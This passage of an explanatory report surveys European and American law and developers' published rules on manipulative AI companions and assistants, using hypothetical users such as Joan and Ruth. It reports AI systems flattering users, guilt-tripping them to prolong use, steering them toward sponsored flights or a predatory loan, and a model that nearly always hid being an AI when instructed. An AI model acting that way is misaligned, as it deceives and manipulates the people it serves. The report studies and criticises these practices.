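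The European Commission announced guidance on the article in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields repeats one of the guidance's examples of a deceptive technique, a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice. A care robot that spoke to a resident in her son's voice would come close to this example, though a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

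A second ban in Article 5 applies whatever technique a system uses. It covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again only where significant harm results or is likely. According to EPR, a network of organisations that serve people with disabilities, the guidelines say the aim is to stop systems from "exploiting cognitive and other limitations". Ruth's dementia would surely count. If her seal persuaded her to give away her savings, its maker would be in serious legal trouble, but an hour of mistaken comfort is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

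Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users can complain to a national authority. The Act gives them no right to sue, although approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions.

Joan's developer probably meets the first condition, because it designed the question at two minutes to eleven to work without her noticing. The last condition is the main obstacle, since twenty minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. But the Act's preamble counts harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could consider a whole year of short nights. It would then have to show that the lost sleep damaged her health and that the tuning caused it, rather than her worries about her son.

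Most of the manipulation in the earlier cases falls below this threshold. A companion app does no significant harm just by pleading with someone to stay another minute and a half, and neither does an assistant that recommends an estate agent slightly worse than the best one. Joan was better off on the night she stayed up and saved her son a penalty. Article 5 roughly follows the view that manipulation is wrong because of the harm it does, so a company can breach a user's trust without violating the article.

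There is a case for setting the threshold this high, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. With a lower threshold, a ban that carries such heavy fines might apply to a friendly tone of voice. Europe's older law on unfair commercial practices covers some of the milder cases. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices that affect consumers' decisions, even when they cause no significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as one of those decisions, so this law is a more promising basis for Joan's complaint.

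It is unclear whether Article 5 requires an intent to harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that purposefully manipulative techniques are banned only if the company supplying or using the system intends to cause significant harm. On that reading, the ban would hardly ever apply to commercial developers, which want users' time and don't intend to harm them. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the article, which covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. Until a court decides, developers have some room to argue that they meant no harm.

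### European notices and the fine against Replika's maker

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The requirement covers systems at every level of risk, except where the AI is obvious from the context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This year's amendments to the Act postponed several other duties but not this one, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission announced guidance two weeks before the requirement took effect (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026), but formal adoption had to wait for translations (European Commission, 2026).

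According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the rule covers humanoid robots and companion devices as well as chatbots. The notice must be clear and accessible and come no later than the first interaction.

Joan already knows that her assistant is software, so the exception may apply to it, and she would learn nothing new from a notice anyway. The rule matters more for Ruth's seal. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*, a guide for Irish developers, reports that under draft guidance from May, robot pets that closely imitate animals would probably need a notice. If the final guidance is the same on this point, the maker of the seal will have to tell Ruth what it is. She may not understand the notice, or may forget it by the next visit. The notice would do more good if the home also had to give it to Joan.

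A European regulator has already fined a companion developer, but under privacy law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the maker of Replika. It found that when it first intervened, in February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for the ways it used people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no system for checking ages, although the company said it excluded minors. The age checks Luka added later still had faults. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

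None of these findings concerns the vows, the lifetime subscriptions or how companions behaved towards users attached to them. Privacy law protects some of what users disclose in trust. Someone who told her Replika about her marriage was entitled to know what the company would do with that information. But the law offers much less to a user who complains that the companion made her feel guilty for logging off.

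### American state laws on companion chatbots

DLA Piper (2026) counted seven American states that had passed laws on harmful conversations with chatbots by May 2026. New York and California passed theirs first and have since added stricter laws to protect children. The table compares their laws with Connecticut's.

| Law | Rules for all users | Extra rules for minors | Who can sue | Status in December 2026 |
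|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours; procedure for users who mention suicide | None | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; suicide procedure | Break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
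| Connecticut, SB 5 | Similar notice; suicide and violence procedure; no claiming to be human | Ban on manipulation meant to prolong use; no romance | Attorney general | Companion rules start in January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Age check, or children's protections for everyone | Limits on flattery, memory, ads and time | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm, and their parents | Takes effect in January 2027; most duties start in July |
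| New York, 2026 | Children's rules until the company has checked the user's age | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation | Starts in January 2027 |

The older New York law describes systems like Joan's with some precision. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. It does so by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The late-night question about Joan's son has most of these features. But the law uses them only to decide which systems it covers, and then requires two things of those systems. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services, and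 the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice. The company may go on asking about her son, provided that it reminds her every three hours that she isn't talking to a human. (The New York Legislature's *Section 1703* sets the daily penalty.)

The company might also argue that Joan's assistant falls outside the law, which exempts systems mainly designed and marketed for research, technical assistance or efficiency. California has no exemption this broad. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over time. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

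SB 243 is unusual in letting injured users sue, but they can sue only over the duties it contains, none of which concerns engagement. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use and required regular independent audits. The legislature dropped both before passing the bill. A Californian in Joan's position therefore gets a suicide-prevention procedure but probably no notice that the assistant is an AI, since she already knows.

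Connecticut's law gives adults a little more. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks. This requirement is close to what Gausen and colleagues proposed. The governor signed the act on 27 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

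However, the law leaves out some of the companies best placed to comply. It does not apply to a developer that supplies a model to another business without deciding on its own how that business will use it. The developer decides in training whether the model will obey an instruction to pose as a human, but if the model obeys, the business that wrote the instruction is liable, not the developer. The law also exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as supporting residents in a care facility, unless the company markets them as companions. It wouldn't cover Ruth's seal either, because the seal doesn't talk.

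### Children's rules that adults might want

The new protections for minors address much of what went wrong in the earlier cases. Connecticut's ban covers chatbots that simulate "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when a young user tries to leave. It also covers excessive praise, isolating users from their families, and telling them they must buy something to keep the relationship going. The ban applies only to techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company that had only been careless in training its chatbot could still defend itself.

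Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, has a similar list. The text published by CalMatters (2026) bars companies from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, or using personal details from the chat to target ads at a child. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, and children can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Neither this list nor Connecticut's names the promise of "one more thing", the tactic that kept people longest in the farewell experiment. But both forbid discouraging a young user from taking a break, and a court could read that ban to cover the tactic.

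New York's new law goes furthest. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. It covers nearly any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal information from an earlier session among the banned features. A company can't avoid the law through its terms of service, because any clause that waives liability is void.

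The company must apply these rules to every user until it has checked that the user is an adult, and it can't take the user's word for it. If Joan lives in New York, then from January her assistant may not flatter her or bring up what she said about her son the night before, unless the company has checked that she is an adult.

The usual reason for giving adults fewer protections than children is that adults can decide for themselves. That is a good reason to let them have an assistant that remembers how badly they have been sleeping, since they may want one, but a much weaker reason to let a company make them feel guilty when they say goodnight, which they never asked for. Legislators could give adults the same protections by default and let them switch off the ones they don't want. California already allows companies to apply the children's protections to everyone, but a company that earns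 more from longer conversations has little reason to do so.

Connecticut also has one of the few rules about changes to a service. Since October, a company that sells an AI subscription has had to tell customers in writing whether it may limit or remove features, and get their acceptance. Such a notice would have helped Replika's subscribers in 2023 by telling them that Luka could change their companions, though not when it was about to do so. The rule doesn't cover free services.

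It is unclear whether families can sue to enforce Connecticut's rules protecting children. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that they can. The Act gives enforcement "solely" to the attorney general, but it expressly rules out private suits only for the rules that protect all users, which may explain the firm's reading.

Federal opposition adds to the uncertainty. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on free-speech grounds. Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order can't override a state law. But New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's "personal opinions" is broad enough to invite a free-speech challenge.

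### Unfair and deceptive practices

American adults get more protection from an older, more general law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts in almost any business. Most states have similar laws. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. State attorneys general enforce the state laws, as in the suits against OpenAI, and some states let consumers sue too.

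A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to injure anyone, so this standard covers cases that Article 5 leaves out. If Joan's developer tuned the assistant to keep people talking but advertised that it never did, the advertisement would be false, and the FTC would not have to prove that Joan lost sleep. Presenting a paid recommendation as the assistant's own impartial judgment would probably be deceptive too.

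If the developer promised nothing, the FTC would have to argue either that its silence misled people or that the tuning was unfair. An unfair practice has to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. That standard fits this kind of tuning much better than Europe's threshold does. If a million people each lost twenty minutes a night, they would lose about 120 million hours a year.

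The FTC could argue that Joan's injury was hard to avoid because she couldn't take precautions against a tactic she didn't know about. The company would reply, correctly, that she could have put the phone down. It would have a better defence once it told her about the tuning. Under its policy, the FTC gives little weight to emotional harm alone, so users who only grieved for a companion would have a weak case.

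### What developers promise

Some developers have published detailed rules for their models. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and released a long version in January 2026. The rules forbid Claude to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. They include a test much like Baier's: if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. In the same document, Anthropic opposes flattery and training for engagement. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, because the conversations help, not because they feel compelled to.

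OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. The Model Spec tells models not to flatter users, steer them in pursuit of the models' own agendas, or treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal. OpenAI has separately promised to keep ads from affecting ChatGPT's answers.

Both companies also sell their models to other businesses, whose interests may conflict with those of the people who talk to the model. Anthropic's constitution lets a business restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them. For example, a bank could have Claude discuss only the bank's own loans, but could not have it assure a customer that no cheaper loan exists. Claude is also not supposed to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, whatever role the business assigns it. OpenAI lets businesses customise its models within limits it sets, and says it won't allow anyone to use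 them for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

Such promises matter a good deal on Hawley's account of trust, which Bennett extends to companies, because they can turn mere reliance on a company into trust, which the company can then betray. A published rule is also a much more exact guide to what Joan's developer has committed to than the assistant's manner is.

Few users will ever read these documents, but Joan could still be betrayed through a promise she has never seen. Similarly, a patient who hasn't read a hospital's hygiene rules can still complain when a surgeon ignores them, because she trusted the hospital to take proper care and the rules help to show what proper care meant there. The legal test for deception is harder to meet. A regulator has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers, which is easier with an advertisement than with a long document that hardly anyone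 opens.

A company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes. If it announces the new version, it may fairly apply it to what happens afterwards, but it must still meet the obligations it already has. A friend who promises on Monday to keep a secret and withdraws the promise on Tuesday still has to keep what he heard on Monday. The FTC took a similar view in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the change to data it already held. Joan's developer could therefore drop its rule against training on engagement, but it would wrong her if it then used years of her old confidences to keep her talking.

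A company that publishes nothing avoids much of this legal exposure. Developers that make careful promises are the easiest to catch breaking them, while the maker of a pushy companion app can say it never claimed to be anything else. This is a good argument for putting the most important promises into law. Developers commit to even less in a draft than in finished rules. Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026, and users can hold the company to very little of it until the company adopts it.

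### Whether models keep to the rules

Developers train a model to follow their rules, but they can't guarantee that it will. The model sometimes breaks a rule, which doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has broken a promise. Researchers have tested several of the relevant behaviours, though most of these tests weren't designed to audit a company's own rules.

The results on honesty about being an AI are poor. In the RealityTest study, a one-sentence instruction nearly always stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from disclosing that it was an AI. Some of its answers may have dodged the question without denying that it was an AI, which would comply with the wording of Anthropic's rule but still leave a person who sincerely wanted to know without an answer. Newer models have replaced this one and may do better.

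The flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues is the most useful evidence on how other businesses treat users. A developer could call the models' preference for sponsored flights ordinary customisation, since shops also promote what earns them most. GPT-5.1's frequent suggestion of a predatory loan is harder to defend, because the business would profit from the loan and the user would be worse off for following the advice.

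OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy did not stop the company from releasing an update in April 2025 that flattered users. The rule seems to have helped mainly afterwards, by giving OpenAI and its critics an agreed description of what had gone wrong.

No outsider can test the promise that matters most to Joan, that nobody trains the assistant to keep her talking, because only the company's own records would show how it makes those decisions. One solution would be independent audits like those Adam's Law requires. The law gives auditors access to all the documents they reasonably need, forbids companies to make the auditors' fee depend on the result, and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. But the first audits of existing chatbots aren't due until 2029, smaller companies are exempt until 2032, and the auditors will check only what the law requires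 for children.

The table lists what developers might owe their users, including the measures Lange derives from his four fiduciary duties, and what protection adults currently have.

| What a developer might owe | Law | Published promise | Gap for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit that the system is an AI | Article 50; state notice rules; Connecticut's ban on claiming to be human | Anthropic: Claude won't deny it to anyone who sincerely asks | Connecticut exempts many model suppliers, and models often obey instructions to hide it |
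| Let people leave without pressure | Minors' rules in three states from 2027 | Anthropic opposes encouraging compulsive use | Adults need proof of significant harm in Europe under Article 5, or of an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Give honest opinions, not flattery | The same minors' rules | Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose flattery | No specific rule |
| Keep hidden payments out of advice | Laws against deception | OpenAI says ads don't affect answers | Outsiders can't detect a slant that comes from training |
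| Stop training on engagement | Partial limits for minors | Anthropic opposes it | Only internal records would show a breach |
| Give warning of changes and withdrawals | Connecticut's notice to subscribers | OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o | No minimum period, and no warning for free users |
| Protect confidences, including in a sale | EU privacy law; California's ban on selling children's chatbot data from July 2027 | Company privacy policies | Americans depend largely on the policy and, in a bankruptcy, on the judge |
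| Look for harm that builds up slowly | Suicide procedures; California's risk assessments for children | OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases | Nobody has to look for growing isolation or dependence |
| Protect people who can't understand the system | Article 5's ban on exploiting disability; Article 50 | None aimed at care robots | High harm threshold, and notices that the user may not understand |
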